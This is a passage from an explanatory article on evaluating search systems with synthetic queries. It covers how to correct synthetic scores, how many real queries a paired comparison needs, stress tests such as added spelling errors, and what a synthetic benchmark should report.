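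Some teams have no real queries for a new search system. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, propose using the gaps between real and synthetic results on comparable past tasks to correct the synthetic result on the new one. Suppose a company has measured that gap on 19 earlier sites, and the synthetic score was too high by between 0.05 and 0.35. If the synthetic score on the new site is 0.85, the real score has a 90% chance of being between 0.50 and 0.80, ignoring sampling error and provided nothing sets the new site apart from the earlier ones.

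Tan and Zrnic tested the idea on opinion surveys, using 33 results from an earlier survey. Intervals that treated the synthetic answers as real were too narrow and badly biased. The wider intervals contained the true values as often as intended. For search, a company's own earlier sites would be a much better guide than the published studies, whose gaps range from almost nothing at Weights & Biases to 0.37 in Warsaw.

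### How many real queries a comparison takes

When two systems answer the same queries, only the queries on which their results differ help to separate them. Suppose exactly one system succeeds on a share d of the queries, and the true difference in Hit@5 is δ. The number of queries needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ (80% power). Suppose the systems differ on 20% of queries and the true difference is 5 points, so that one system wins on 12.5% of queries and the other on 7.5%. Then N = 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025 ≈ 620.

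| Queries on which exactly one system succeeds | 2-point difference | 5-point difference | 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 930 | 230 |

Kucia and Gawlik advise collecting 50 to 100 real queries before launch. That is enough to discover that users write short questions or ask about one page far more often than the others. But if two systems differ on 20% of queries, 100 queries are only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 12 points or more.

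Twins could somewhat reduce the number of real queries needed, depending on how strongly the difference between the two systems' scores on real queries correlates with the difference on the twins. If that correlation is 0.3, the number falls from 620 to about 560. The correlation could be weak even if each system's own scores on real queries and twins are closely related.

Several common situations require more than 620 queries. Queries from the same person tend to resemble one another, so four queries from each of 155 people usually give less information than 620 from different people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Comparing many systems also requires a stricter significance threshold for each pair. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and the simplest adjustment raises the required number of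 queries from 620 to about 1,330. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) found that significance tests had almost no power with few queries.

Sample-size calculators can also mislead. Many assume that each system answers a different set of questions, and Kotawala shows that a common shortcut for adapting their output gives only half the required number. In one example, three widely used tools led to 515 when the correct answer was 1,028. Kotawala suggests publishing the number of queries divided by the number needed to detect the observed difference. A value below 1 means the benchmark is too small to detect the gap it reports.

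### Stress tests that need no real twin

Some questions about a search system don't depend on how closely its test queries resemble real ones. A developer could add one spelling mistake to each of 500 synthetic queries and compare Hit@5 before and after. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the system handles spelling mistakes badly. The developer still needs real queries to find out how often users make such mistakes, and therefore how much the fault matters.

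*SPECTRA* (Liang, 2026) generates a whole test collection with a program that assigns each document a main topic and a secondary one, fills it with artificial words linked to those topics, and labels its relevance to each query by fixed rules. The program can also add distracting words from unrelated topics while keeping the other settings the same. In a collection of 20,000 documents, BM25's nDCG@10 fell from 1.00 to 0.43 as the share of distracting text rose from 2% to 36%.

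At 24%, a cruder method that counts matching words scored 0.90, against 0.84 for BM25. Liang explains that repetition was an unusually strong clue to relevance in these documents, and BM25 gives less credit for each repeat. The result is useful for understanding BM25 but is no reason to replace it on real text. The artificial words also have no meaning, so the test can't show how a dense system would perform. Liang recommends using such collections to check that indexes, filters and scoring code work at full scale before a team pays for human judgements.

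### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can judge a synthetic benchmark only if they know how its builders made the queries. An entry for the bicycle repair site might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | Model name and exact version, date of use, temperature |
| Prompt | Full text, including any example queries and their source |
| What the generator saw | The whole target page, but no real queries |
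| Filters | 2,400 queries written; 310 removed for naming the answer; 90 removed by a reviewer |
| Real sample | 300 queries from 280 people, taken from the site's log in March; 45 had no answer on the site |
| Results | Each system's score and standard error on real and synthetic queries separately |

The number of queries each filter removed matters as well as the filter's rule, because a filter for answer-side terms can also make a benchmark harder. Liang recommends also releasing the random seeds and relevance labels so that others can rebuild the collection.

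Results for real and synthetic queries must be reported separately, because a combined score can hide a problem with the synthetic ones. For the 2023 Deep Learning track, Craswell and colleagues found that scores on the whole collection were very close to scores on its real queries alone. That is weak evidence that the synthetic queries are reliable, because 51 of the 82 queries were real and counted toward both scores. If every synthetic query had scored 0.10 too high, the overall score would have risen by only 0.04.

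The entry also needs a date and an exact model version because a successful check applies only to the conditions tested. Tigre and Souto tie their checks to a particular type of question, model version, prompt, population and time. If the repair site switches to a newer generator, it can keep its 300 real queries, but it has to write new twins and measure the gap again.
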